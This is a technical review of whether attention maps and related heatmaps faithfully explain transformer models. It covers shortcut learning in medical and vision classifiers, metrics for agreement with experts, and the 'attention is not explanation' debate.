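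*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) also describes rollout maps of Vision Transformers as noisy and not specific to a class. It correctly attributes this in part to rollout leaving out the non-linear parts of the network. It also says that rollout ignores the connections that carry each vector past a layer, which is not quite right, since rollout represents them crudely with the identity matrix.

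Depth creates a further problem because multiplying matrices of this kind can make the rows more and more alike, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) point out in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. If the two-token model had another layer like layer 1, A's row would go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75), closer to B's row of (0, 1). In transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, Biccari and colleagues found that the largest difference between any two rows shrank with depth.

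When the rows are nearly the same, a rollout map for the classification token hardly differs from one for any other position. Biccari and colleagues stress that this similarity alone is not evidence that the model has learned anything. They found that trained and untrained models favoured different input variables, but the experiments did not show that those variables mattered for the prediction. They use rollout to diagnose how attention propagates, not to explain the model's answers.

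In language models that generate text, the mask gives early tokens more chances to pass information on. Abnar and Zuidema therefore expected rollout and flow to favour early tokens, and advised correcting for the number of positions each token can read. When *AtMan* applied an adapted form of rollout to a generative model that takes images, it found large artifacts on the last two image patches, perhaps also because of the mask. On photographs with labelled objects, rollout's average precision was 43.6, against 65.5 for the paper's own method.

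### Testing layers against a model's own answers

*AnswerMap* (September 2026) tests attention maps from different layers of the same model. The main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, an open 36-layer model that answers questions about images. The researchers asked the model to point at an object that matched a description, then checked whether each layer's attention map was high at the point the model gave.

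Agreement peaked at layer 15 and was negative in the last layer. In a fuller test on 800 examples, the researchers correlated the coordinates of each map's weighted centre with those of the model's point. The correlation was 0.224 for layer 15 and −0.036 for the last layer. With 800 examples, −0.036 is indistinguishable from zero, and random maps scored 0.048, so the last-layer map was unrelated to the point rather than opposed to it.

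Layer 15 was also a poor map. On another measure, the probability that a map ranks the spot the model pointed at above a random spot, layer 15 scored 0.380 and the last layer 0.464, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers attribute the low scores to attention sinks, which stay in the same place whatever the question is. The centre of the layer 15 map apparently shifted a little towards the correct object, while its brightest cells lay elsewhere. The result does not hold for every model, since the best layer in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.634, which is above chance.

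A model's answers may not rely on the regions it points to, so the researchers also ran a deletion test. They divided each image into 64 cells, turned the eight highest-scoring cells grey and asked the question again. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the full image. TextVQA questions are about text in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and how they relate.

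| How the eight cells were chosen | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Greying one cell at a time (occlusion) | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention, layer 15 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Random, avoiding every method's cells | 3.3% | 2.7% |

Removing an eighth of an image sometimes changes the answer regardless of what was there, so the random deletions are essential as a baseline. Last-layer attention beat that baseline on TextVQA but not on GQA. Blurring the cells instead of greying them gave a similar result on TextVQA, 19.6 per cent against 8.7 per cent for random cells. Last-layer attention also did no better than chance on GQA questions whose answer was not yes or no.

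Using layer 15 instead of the last layer made almost no difference to the deletion results, although layer 15 had agreed better with the model's pointing. Rollout, which combines all the layers, was close to random on both sets. So replacing the last layer with another layer, or with a product of all the layers, does not necessarily give a faithful map. A few individual heads may still do better. Earlier work used a calibration set to find heads that locate objects, but AnswerMap tested only a version without calibration, which performed at noise level.

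The proposed method, AnswerMap, doesn't use attention. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model one strip at a time and asks whether the object in question is there. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. With a blank image the map was flat, and with a different image it had no relation to the original point, so the question alone did not determine where the map was bright. If two objects in different rows and columns match the question, AnswerMap also marks the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column. But the comparison between attention and random cells doesn't depend on how good AnswerMap is.

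### Narrowing in the middle, widening at the end

In robot control, a last-layer map can fail to show which object earlier layers focused on. *VAT* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) added "action tokens" to a Vision Transformer. These tokens attend to the image patches in every layer, and their final vectors determine the robot's next movements. In a version built on SigLIP 2, a vision model trained to match images with text, attention was spread over the scene at first, narrowed to the key object in later layers, then spread out again in the final layer.

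The action tokens could have picked up information about the object in earlier layers and kept it in the residual stream, so that the last layer could gather something else. The final map alone therefore doesn't show that the model never located the object. Li, Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Their heatmaps are a few examples, averaged over all heads and action tokens, so the final spread may come from the averaging. In a version built on DINOv2, attention drifted to the background instead.

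An experiment on the same system also suggests that the layers supply different information. When the action tokens could use only features from the vision model's second-to-last layer, the average success rate fell from 98.15 to 91.55 per cent. Most of the drop came from long, multi-step tasks, where success fell from 96.8 to 74.6 per cent. Success rose slightly on two of the four groups of tasks. The experiment tested what the features contain rather than where attention goes, but it suggests that late features are a poor substitute for features from the whole sequence of layers.

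### Where in the network a shortcut sits

Comparing only the last layer works best if shortcut-trained and healthy models differ there. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to learning a shortcut. They trained image classifiers on clean data and on data with a shortcut, then built hybrids in which some layers learned from the clean data and the rest from the shortcut data.

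One of their measures shows how strongly a network's earlier layers encode the shortcut. It is the share of the extra error that disappears when those layers learn from clean data while all later layers still learn from data with the shortcut. Moving the boundary between earlier and later layers forward one group at a time shows how much each group adds. The table gives the results for DeiT-Ti, a small Vision Transformer, with its layers in four equal groups.

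| Shortcut | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit printed in the corner | 40.3% | 39.5% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Background behind a bird | 19.1% | 30.3% | 24.6% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Gender as a cue to hair colour | 5.1% | 8.7% | 18.5% | 58.9% | 7.2% |

The step that turns patches into vectors accounts for the remaining one or two per cent. The model encoded the simple visual mark early and the more abstract cue late. A last-layer comparison is therefore least direct for a mark in the corner, the kind of shortcut researchers most often plant. The last layer may still attend to the marked corner, but nearly all of the encoding happens before the final quarter, and by then the information may have moved elsewhere.

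No single group of layers held the whole shortcut. When Tsoy and Konstantinov measured the groups one at a time for the corner digit, the shares added up to about 150 per cent, so the layers depend on one another. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of attention weights, because it swapped whole groups of layers, including their feed-forward parts.

In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained a base-size Vision Transformer to tell benign from malignant skin lesions and looked at its attention. Nearly half of the benign training images, but none of the malignant ones, contained a coloured calibration sticker. On a test set with stickers added to malignant images, the model averaged 83 per cent accuracy, but only 16 per cent on the group of images where it did worst.

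For one example image, the researchers displayed where a patch on the lesion attended in each layer. In layers 8 and 9 (numbered from 0 to 11), the patch attended strongly to the sticker, and in layer 9 four of the twelve heads did so. This looks like the two-token example in a real model. If those heads copied information about the sticker, a last-layer map that highlighted the lesion would look reassuring even though the lesion's position held information about the sticker.

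The evidence for this is still thin. Le and colleagues report attention weights from only one image, and they did not switch off the four heads to see whether the diagnosis changed. They also give no matching map from before training, which matters because Muhumuza and Kalenzi's X-ray model attended to corner text before it was trained on any X-rays.

Le and colleagues found firmer evidence by retraining only the final classification layer of the trained transformer, using data in which the sticker no longer predicted the diagnosis. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 16 to 76 per cent. Tsoy and Konstantinov found something similar for the digit in the corner. When the layers before the classifier had learned from shortcut data, training only the classifier on clean data removed about 80 per cent of the extra error.

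Changing the classifier leaves every attention weight unchanged. Le and colleagues' original and retrained models would therefore produce identical heatmaps for any image, in every layer, although one followed the shortcut far more than the other.

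## When a heatmap matches what an expert expects

Le and colleagues' two skin-lesion models produced the same heatmap. If it had covered the lesion exactly, a dermatologist might have approved of both models, including the one that relied on the sticker. The approval would rest on the common inference that a model diagnoses from the disease if its heatmap covers the diseased area, where an expert would also look.

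The inference can fail at its first step, because a model can attend to the right region but base its decision on something else. In the two-patch example, the last-layer map covered only the lesion, although an earlier layer had already passed along information about the hospital's stamp.

Even if the model uses the region, the region may contain a shortcut. If most X-rays of collapsed lungs in a training set were taken after a doctor inserted a chest drain, a model could learn to detect the drain, which lies in or next to the area a radiologist would mark. A 14-by-14 grid can't separate the drain from the edge of the lung, because on an X-ray 35 centimetres wide each patch is about 2.5 centimetres across and can hold both.

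An expert's marking also shows only what a person would use. A radiologist may outline a breast tumour while a model uses a real sign of disease elsewhere in the breast, so a mismatch does not prove that the model took a shortcut. A match does not prove sound reasoning either, because agreement with an expert measures whether a heatmap is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its decision.

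The strength of a match as evidence against a shortcut depends on how often models that learned a shortcut also produce matching maps. Suppose the maps cover the tumour for 80 per cent of models that learned a shortcut and 90 per cent of models that did not. If half of all models learned a shortcut, a matching map lowers the probability that a given model did so from 50 to only 47 per cent.

### Counting agreement pixel by pixel

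In *Is our attention misplaced?*, Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026) trained a base-size Vision Transformer and ResNet50, a convolutional network, to separate healthy from diseased images in one public collection of chest X-rays and one of mammograms. They reported that the transformer's maps agreed with radiologists' markings on 94.72 per cent of pixels for chest X-rays and 96.96 per cent for mammograms, compared with 88.07 and 94.85 per cent for ResNet50.

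The transformer's maps came from attention rollout, which combines attention from all the layers. For ResNet50, the researchers greyed out parts of the image and recorded how the output changed. They applied a threshold of 0.5 to both kinds of map, so each pixel was either marked or unmarked, and compared the results with the radiologists' annotations. A pixel counted as agreement if it was marked in both the map and the annotations, or in neither.

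Most of a typical medical image is unmarked, so the areas that both the heatmap and the radiologist leave unmarked can dominate the score. In the example below, an image has 100 cells and the radiologist marks 4 of them. The last column shows intersection over union, which is the number of cells that both mark divided by the number that at least one marks.

| Map | Cells marked | Correctly marked | Agreement | Intersection over union |
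|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 96% | 0 |
| Misses the tumour | 4 | 0 | 92% | 0 |
| Covers half the tumour | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.50 |
| Covers the tumour and a margin | 12 | 4 | 92% | 0.33 |

A blank map scores 96 per cent, higher than a map that covers the whole tumour and a margin around it. The map that covers the tumour scores no higher than a third map that misses it entirely.

Healthy images raise the score further, because Zhu and colleagues averaged over the whole test set. Healthy images have no markings, so a blank map agrees with the radiologist on every pixel. The paper's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity figures imply that about two-thirds of the chest X-rays in the test set were healthy. A blank map would therefore match the transformer's 94.72 per cent if the radiologists' boxes covered, on average, 17 per cent of a diseased image. For the mammograms, about half of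 which were healthy, the boxes would need to cover roughly 6 per cent. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much of the images the radiologists marked or what a blank map would score, so it is unclear how much of the agreement concerns disease.

The transformer's lead over ResNet50 is also hard to interpret. When markings are small, a method that marks fewer pixels tends to score higher, so rollout may have scored higher just because it marked fewer pixels than the greying method. The transformer was also first trained on medical images, while ResNet50 kept fixed features from ordinary photographs and learned only a new final classifier.

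Despite the higher agreement, the transformer found only 61 per cent of the diseased cases on the chest X-rays, compared with 79 per cent for ResNet50, although the transformer's overall accuracy was higher. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the transformer's attention is not misplaced. They acknowledge that radiologists differ from one another and that the boxes on the chest X-rays include irrelevant pixels, but they don't discuss the shared empty areas.

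### One architecture with four starting points

Results are more mixed with measures that ignore shared empty areas. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) trained the same base-size Vision Transformer from four starting points. One was random weights. The other three were weights learned from ordinary photographs by predicting labels, by DINO's label-free method, or by a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden patches.

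The researchers trained each version on four medical datasets, which gave 16 models. Medical experts then drew boxes around the disease in 50 images from each dataset. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box. The table lists each model's diagnostic accuracy, then the hit rate of its last-layer attention map from the classification token.

| Dataset | Random start | Labels | DINO | MAE |
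|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-Child (colon polyps) | 96.0% / 96% | 99.7% / 36% | 99.6% / 68% | 99.6% / 96% |
| DUKE (breast tumours, MRI) | 74.6% / 18% | 78.9% / 30% | 78.5% / 52% | 79.8% / 36% |
| Kvasir (inflamed oesophagus) | 69.3% / 98% | 85.3% / 88% | 85.0% / 96% | 85.5% / 82% |
| MURA (bone abnormalities) | 70.2% / 40% | 80.6% / 94% | 81.0% / 90% | 82.2% / 76% |

Models with better agreement were not reliably better at diagnosis. On Kvasir, the least accurate model had the highest hit rate, and on the polyp images, the most accurate model had the lowest. Large boxes may explain some of the high scores. Chung and colleagues warn that the boxes in Kvasir and MURA often include healthy tissue, which inflates the results. A heatmap that always peaked in the middle of the image might also score well on such boxes, but the study reports no such baseline.

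Chung and colleagues compared attention maps with Grad-CAM and with a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that works backwards from a class score through every layer, using gradients as well as attention. For the polyp model that started from random weights, the hit rates were 96 per cent for attention, 64 per cent for Grad-CAM and 54 per cent for the Chefer method. All three used the same model and images, so the differences come entirely from how the maps were made. A high or low agreement score may therefore reflect the mapping method more than the model.

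Attention had the highest average hit rate across all 16 models, at 69 per cent, followed by the Chefer method at 64 and Grad-CAM at 47. The researchers also measured overlap by drawing the tightest box around the brightest 5 per cent of each map and computing its intersection over union with the expert's box. On this measure, the Chefer method came first with an average of 0.39, ahead of attention at 0.36 and Grad-CAM at 0.27, and it beat attention for 13 of the 16 models. However, a single bright patch in a far corner, such as an attention sink, can stretch the box across most of the image.

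Chung and colleagues recommend attention maps for finding the single most important location and the Chefer method for other purposes, but they caution that judging methods against expert markings may make the wrong one look best, mainly because of spurious correlations. If a model relies on a hospital's stamp, a faithful map that highlights the stamp will score zero against the expert's markings, while an unfaithful map that highlights the tumour will score well. Choosing methods by their agreement with experts could therefore favour those that hide a model's shortcuts.

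### Steering a model towards what experts look at

Zhu and colleagues suggest making agreement with experts part of the training objective. Ma, Zhao and colleagues had already tried to steer Vision Transformers towards expert gaze in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (2022). They recorded the eye movements of a radiologist with ten years of experience as they read 410 mammograms, then turned the points where the radiologist's gaze rested into a 14-by-14 heatmap. In one version, the model kept the 49 patches with the most gaze and blanked out the other 147 before the first layer.

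Blanking patches can remove useful context, so Ma and colleagues added the original patch vectors back just before the last layer. Because that layer can read from every patch, information from any shortcut in the background can still reach the classification token. The design makes the shortcut harder to use but doesn't rule it out.

The paper presents Grad-CAM maps of four mammograms as a sign that its method corrected shortcut learning. The ordinary transformer's maps are bright on the background, while the guided model's are bright on areas that interested the radiologist. But training blanked out most of the background in every layer except the last, so one would expect the bright areas to move away from it. That change does not by itself show that the diagnoses stopped depending on the background.

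A second paper from the group, *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), replaced the recorded gaze with predictions from a saliency model, a network that estimates where people will look. The researchers masked each batch of training images with a 50% chance, and the finished model needed no mask. They also tried to measure shortcut learning by inspecting the Grad-CAM map of each test image and counting a shortcut if the map highlighted something unrelated to the category, such as the sky in a picture of a house.

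The table compares the ordinary model with the guided one on the mammograms and on FIGRIM, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes.

| Dataset | Model size | Maps judged to show a shortcut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Small | 50.0% → 38.3% | 91.57% → 93.98% |
| Mammograms | Base | 42.2% → 37.1% | 90.36% → 91.57% |
| Mammograms | Large | 43.9% → 19.0% | 90.36% → 92.77% |
| FIGRIM | Small | 43.4% → 35.1% | 95.13% → 94.81% |
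| FIGRIM | Base | 39.5% → 35.9% | 94.97% → 95.28% |
| FIGRIM | Large | 55.5% → 48.9% | 95.60% → 95.13% |

Across four datasets and three model sizes, the shortcut count fell in all 12 comparisons, while accuracy rose in nine and fell in three. Only accuracy and the paper's two related scores are behavioural evidence, because they come from the models' answers. The shortcut count comes from people judging heatmaps. It is evidence of shortcuts only if we already assume that a bright background means the model relied on the background, which is what needs to be proved.

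The behavioural evidence about shortcuts is also weak. The mammogram percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 images, so the gains amount to one or two more correct answers per model. More importantly, the test images came from the same datasets as the training images. A background cue that worked in training would probably still work in the test, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that a model stopped using it.

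On FIGRIM, two of the three models became slightly less accurate as the shortcut count fell. Ma and colleagues attribute the ordinary models' advantage to shortcuts, such as using the sky to recognise skyscrapers. That may be right, but they didn't test it by changing the sky. By the same count, ResNet-101, a convolutional network, had far fewer shortcuts than any of the transformers, at 11.8 per cent, but its accuracy was only 90.1 per cent.

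One control supports the idea that the choice of patches matters. On the mammograms, a small model trained with the radiologist's gaze reached 93.98 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.36 per cent for a model trained with randomly placed masks. The difference is three images, so the result needs a larger test.

Checking a model's answers on data from other sources gives more convincing evidence. The gaze paper's introduction describes an earlier pneumonia classifier that was very accurate on X-rays from one group of hospitals but much worse on X-rays from others, because it had learned to recognise a metal token that marked the hospital. The saliency paper also recommends using several test datasets to catch apparent successes that come from shortcuts.

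Researchers have since moved from masking patches to training models on experts' gaze. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) presents GazeX, a two-billion-parameter chest X-ray model that learns to predict where radiologists' gaze clusters for each finding. It also trains on videos of how their attention moves across the image. *FixationFormer* (2026) uses the path of an expert's gaze to classify chest X-rays, and *GazeRIB* (2026) evaluates training on gaze from several readers.

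Gaze may well be a useful training signal, since it locates evidence that labels alone don't. But once a model has learned to reproduce gaze, a match mainly shows that the training worked and is no longer an independent check on the diagnosis. A model could predict the radiologist's gaze accurately and still base its diagnosis on the hospital's marker.

### Scoring single images by removing tokens

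Ozbulak, who led the group behind the comparison of starting points, also worked on a method that changes the input. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, remove one patch token at a time and run the model again. A token's influence is the size of the change in the model's confidence in the correct class:

$$z_k = |\hat y - \hat y^{(-k)}|$$

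Here $\hat y$ is the confidence with all 196 patches and $\hat y^{(-k)}$ is the confidence without patch $k$. Removing the patch's token avoids covering the patch with a grey or black square, which a model may treat as part of the picture.

The method then compares influence outside and inside a box around the object. The maximum score divides the largest influence outside the box by the largest inside, and the average score does the same with averages. A score above 1 suggests that the model relies on something other than the object.

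Suppose the box holds 20 tokens with an average influence of 0.02 and a maximum of 0.04. Outside it, one token on a watermark has an influence of 0.10 and the other 175 have none. The maximum score is 2.5, which flags the watermark, but the average score is only about 0.03. Kang and colleagues recommend the maximum score when the full influence map is available.

The influence map is closer to a test of reliance than an attention map is, because it comes from changing the input. But comparing it with the box again assumes that the right evidence lies where a person marked it. The method therefore misses shortcuts inside the box and can flag legitimate context outside it. Among correctly classified images in ImageNet, the classes with the highest scores were "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball". The marked objects in these classes are tiny, and Kang and colleagues note that pictures of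 space bars look almost identical to pictures of typewriter keyboards. A model that uses the rest of the keyboard may be using the best evidence available.

To validate the influence maps, Kang and colleagues hid the highest-ranked tokens and measured the change in the model's confidence. For the model trained with labels, hiding the influence maps' top 20 tokens changed confidence by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM's top 20. The influence maps also outperformed Grad-CAM for the DINO and MAE models. However, this test favours the influence maps because they rank tokens by almost exactly the quantity it measures.

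The other evidence consists of examples. High scores picked out photographs where the influential tokens lay on watermarks, and mammograms where they lay outside the breast tissue. These examples look convincing, but the researchers did not plant shortcuts and check how many the method found, so its rates of missed shortcuts and false alarms are unknown.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether last-layer attention could replace the influence maps, since it needs only one run of the model. They recomputed each image's average score from the attention map and correlated it with the original score. For correctly classified images, the correlation was 0.81 for DINO but only 0.33 for MAE and 0.23 for the model trained with labels. In that last model, an ordinary Vision Transformer, attention accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in influence scores, so the amount of attention on the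 object only weakly predicts how sensitive the prediction is to the object. Kang and colleagues advise against relying on attention maps alone to detect spurious correlations.

### When the expert looks for missing peaks

In crystallography, an expert's expectations can be more exact than a box around a tumour. In *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction*, Baggett, Friedman and colleagues (2026) trained a Vision Transformer to classify crystal symmetry from powder X-ray diffraction patterns. Each pattern is a curve with peaks at certain angles. Some symmetries rule out certain peaks, so a crystallographer looks for weak peaks and for gaps where a peak could have been.

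In attention maps, two kinds of transformer spread their attention over small peaks as well as large ones, while a convolutional network's saliency map concentrated on the tallest. The researchers would expect this pattern if the transformers had learned the rules about missing peaks. But the maps came from an earlier stage of the project, and Baggett and colleagues treat them only as suggestive.

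The researchers then made maps for a later model on six real mineral patterns. The model had classified three correctly and assigned the other three to a related group with lower symmetry. In both sets, much of the attention was away from the visible peaks. The misclassified patterns had somewhat more attention in the gaps between peaks, but the researchers call the contrast "modest rather than decisive".

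The model attended slightly more to the gaps when it was wrong. This is the opposite of the simplest expectation, because a crystallographer would look for missing peaks in the gaps. The model may have attended to the right places but been misled by noise there, or the difference may be chance, since there are only three cases on each side.

Baggett and colleagues kept the maps in the supplement as diagnostics and state that they do not prove how the model reasons. They got a clearer result by removing the component that encodes the physical position of each patch. One part of the model predicts a set of symmetry features that should together match a valid group. Without the position component, none of that part's predictions on the real minerals formed a valid combination.

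## The dispute over attention as explanation

The caution of Baggett and colleagues goes back to a dispute that began in 2019, when *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace) argued that attention weights mostly fail to explain a model's predictions. Later that year, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter) replied that this conclusion depended on what one expects of an explanation, and that the experiments had tested attention unfairly.

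### What an explanation would have to do

Jain and Wallace were questioning the habit of taking the bright words in a heatmap to be responsible for the output. If that reading is right, they argue, two things should follow:

- Agreement: the attention weights should rank the words in much the same order as other measures of importance do.
- Uniqueness: a very different attention pattern should give a different output. If it gives the same output, it is an equally good explanation of it.

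Jain and Wallace open with the example of a negative film review. The model attended strongly to the word "waste" and scored the review 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 means positive. When they moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", and left the rest of the model unchanged, the score was still 0.01. They point out that "waste" and "was" cannot both be the main reason for the score.

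Jain and Wallace's main model in "Attention is not Explanation" was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a small classifier turns the average into an answer. They trained the model on seven two-way text classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and one task that required judging how two sentences relate. For comparison, they trained a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

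### Agreement with gradients and removal

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. The first was the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The second was how far the output moved when they deleted one word and ran the model again.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows the average τ for five of the twelve tasks, with a separate figure for each class in tasks that have two.

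| Task | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and removal, LSTM | Attention and gradients, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions needing two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

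A value of 0.37 means the two rankings put about 69 of every 100 pairs in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. At 0.08, the figure is 54. So the LSTM's attention carried a little information about importance, but hardly any on the sports posts.

The last column suggests why. Attention agrees with gradients far better when each vector describes only its own word. In the LSTM, the vector at "waste" may hold information from the whole review, so a large weight there doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself matters.

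Jain and Wallace acknowledge that τ has the weakness of counting every pair of words equally. An average IMDB review has 179 words and therefore 15,931 pairs, and about 94 per cent of those pairs involve none of the five most attended words. Attention could pick out the top five perfectly and still get a low τ if it ranked the unimportant words at random. But the same noise should also have lowered the scores in the last column, which are high. Gradients and removal also agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, except on the sentence-pair task.

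Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing and did not contest it. They directed their reply at the experiments on uniqueness.

### Shuffled and constructed patterns

To test uniqueness, Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. For the film review above, the median change was 0.006. Many other texts also showed small changes, even where a single word had held much of the weight. The main exception was the hospital notes of patients with diabetes. A few words in these notes can be strong evidence of the disease, and shuffling attention away from them changed the prediction a great deal.

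They then searched for the most different pattern that would leave the output almost unchanged. If $\alpha$ is the original attention row and $\tilde\alpha$ the new one, the search for a single pattern is

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the distance between two attention rows. It is 0 for identical rows and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the rows put weight on entirely different words. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the change in the predicted probabilities. The limit on this change, $\epsilon$, was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found attention patterns close to the maximum distance from the original. The texts about patients with diabetes were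 again the exception.

The constructed patterns are weaker evidence than the shuffles, because arithmetic nearly guarantees that such patterns exist. Suppose a text has three words whose vectors are worth 4, 1 and −2 to the score, and the model classifies the text as a positive review if the total is positive.

| Attention row | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 (original) | 2.5 |
| 0.75, 0, 0.25 (constructed) | 2.5 |
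| 0.50, 0, 0.50 (shuffled) | 1.0 |
| 0, 0.50, 0.50 (shuffled) | −0.5 |

The constructed row gives no weight to the second word, puts weight on the third and produces exactly the same score. Yet attention matters in this model, since one of the two shuffles reverses the decision. In a text of 179 words, a search for weights that match a single score has far more freedom. A random shuffle is not chosen to match the score, so if most shuffles leave the output unchanged, the weights do matter little for that text.

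Even then, the shuffle shows only that the decision doesn't rely on the attention weights, and it may still rely on particular words. If an LSTM has copied the effect of "waste" into every vector, any attention pattern will produce a negative score, but deleting "waste" from the review might change the score.

### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the important vectors among those the attention layer averages. This is an easier test to pass than identifying the important input words.

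Serrano and Smith set some of the attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. One model design attended to words and then to sentences, and the other attended to all the words at once. In both, they tested only the final attention layer.

In the recurrent sentence-level models, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision in roughly 9 to 14 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. In 8.7 per cent of the topic questions, removing that sentence changed the decision but removing a random one did not. The reverse happened in 1.3 per cent, so attention was a better guide than chance. But in most texts neither removal changed the decision, although these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Serrano and Smith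 suggest that the evidence was often spread over several sentences, any one of which would have been enough.

"Is Attention Interpretable?" removed attention weights one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. The paper compared ranking by attention weight with a random ranking, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and a ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight. Ranking by attention usually required fewer removals than the random ranking. But in ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the test texts.

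This comparison somewhat favours the gradient, because it estimates the effect of changing a weight and the test then changes the weights. But Serrano and Smith wanted to know whether attention finds the smallest set of items that the decision needs, and a ranking that finds smaller sets still shows that it often doesn't.

They also varied how much the models mixed information before the attention layer. Decisions changed after fewer removals when each vector drew only on its near neighbours, and after fewer still when it drew on no other words. In the models without mixing, attention generally ranked the words at least as well as the gradient did. This fits the contrast Jain and Wallace found between their LSTM and their simpler model.

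### An explanation, or the only one

The first of Wiegreffe and Pinter's two objections to the uniqueness test is that an attention map can be an explanation without being the only one. If a review contains both "terrible" and "boring", and either word would be enough for a negative score, a map that highlights "terrible" isn't false just because another map could have highlighted "boring". Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection, and answer that in such cases a model should highlight every plausible reason.

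Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that Jain and Wallace separated the attention weights from the model that computes them. A trained model computes its attention weights using learned parameters that have to work for every text. Jain and Wallace built a separate attention pattern for each text, and there may be no setting of the parameters that would produce all of those patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore asked which patterns a model could learn to produce.

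They first retrained the LSTM on six of the classification tasks with every attention weight fixed at the same value, to check whether the models needed learned attention at all. The F1 score in the table combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia, chronic or acute | 0.938 | 0.899 |
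| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Short film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News topics | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three tasks, learning where to attend improved results little or not at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that these are poor test cases, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped the two news tasks and kept the short sentences as a borderline case. This removes some of the evidence against attention, but it also raises a problem for people who use heatmaps. A model trained on AG News produces a map for every article, and readers can't tell from the map that equal weights would have done as well.

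Next, they trained the same model from eight different seeds to see how much attention varies when no one tries to change it. The patterns were similar across seeds for the short sentences but differed widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the constructed patterns for those patients look less remarkable. The comparison shows how much variation to expect between normally trained models, but it doesn't show that any of the eight maps is faithful to its own model.

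### Testing the weights in a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the LSTM's learned attention weights single out informative words. They built a simpler network that processes each word independently of its neighbours, fixed its attention weights in advance and trained the rest. If the LSTM's weights do single out informative words, they should help this network too.

They also trained an LSTM to imitate the original model's outputs while attending differently. For each text, training minimised

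$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model, $a$ is the new one, and KL is another measure of how far apart the attention rows are. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the attention further away at the expense of the imitation. Unlike the patterns that Jain and Wallace built text by text, these come from one set of parameters.

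With suitable values of $\lambda$, the new models closely matched the original F1 scores on all four remaining tasks, at average JSDs of 0.41 to 0.51. Moving between 58 and 74 per cent of the attention to words that previously had none would produce distances that large. On the short sentences, attention could move almost anywhere without making the imitation worse. On the other tasks, the imitation got worse as the distance grew, and attention could move much less freely than the text-by-text method had suggested.

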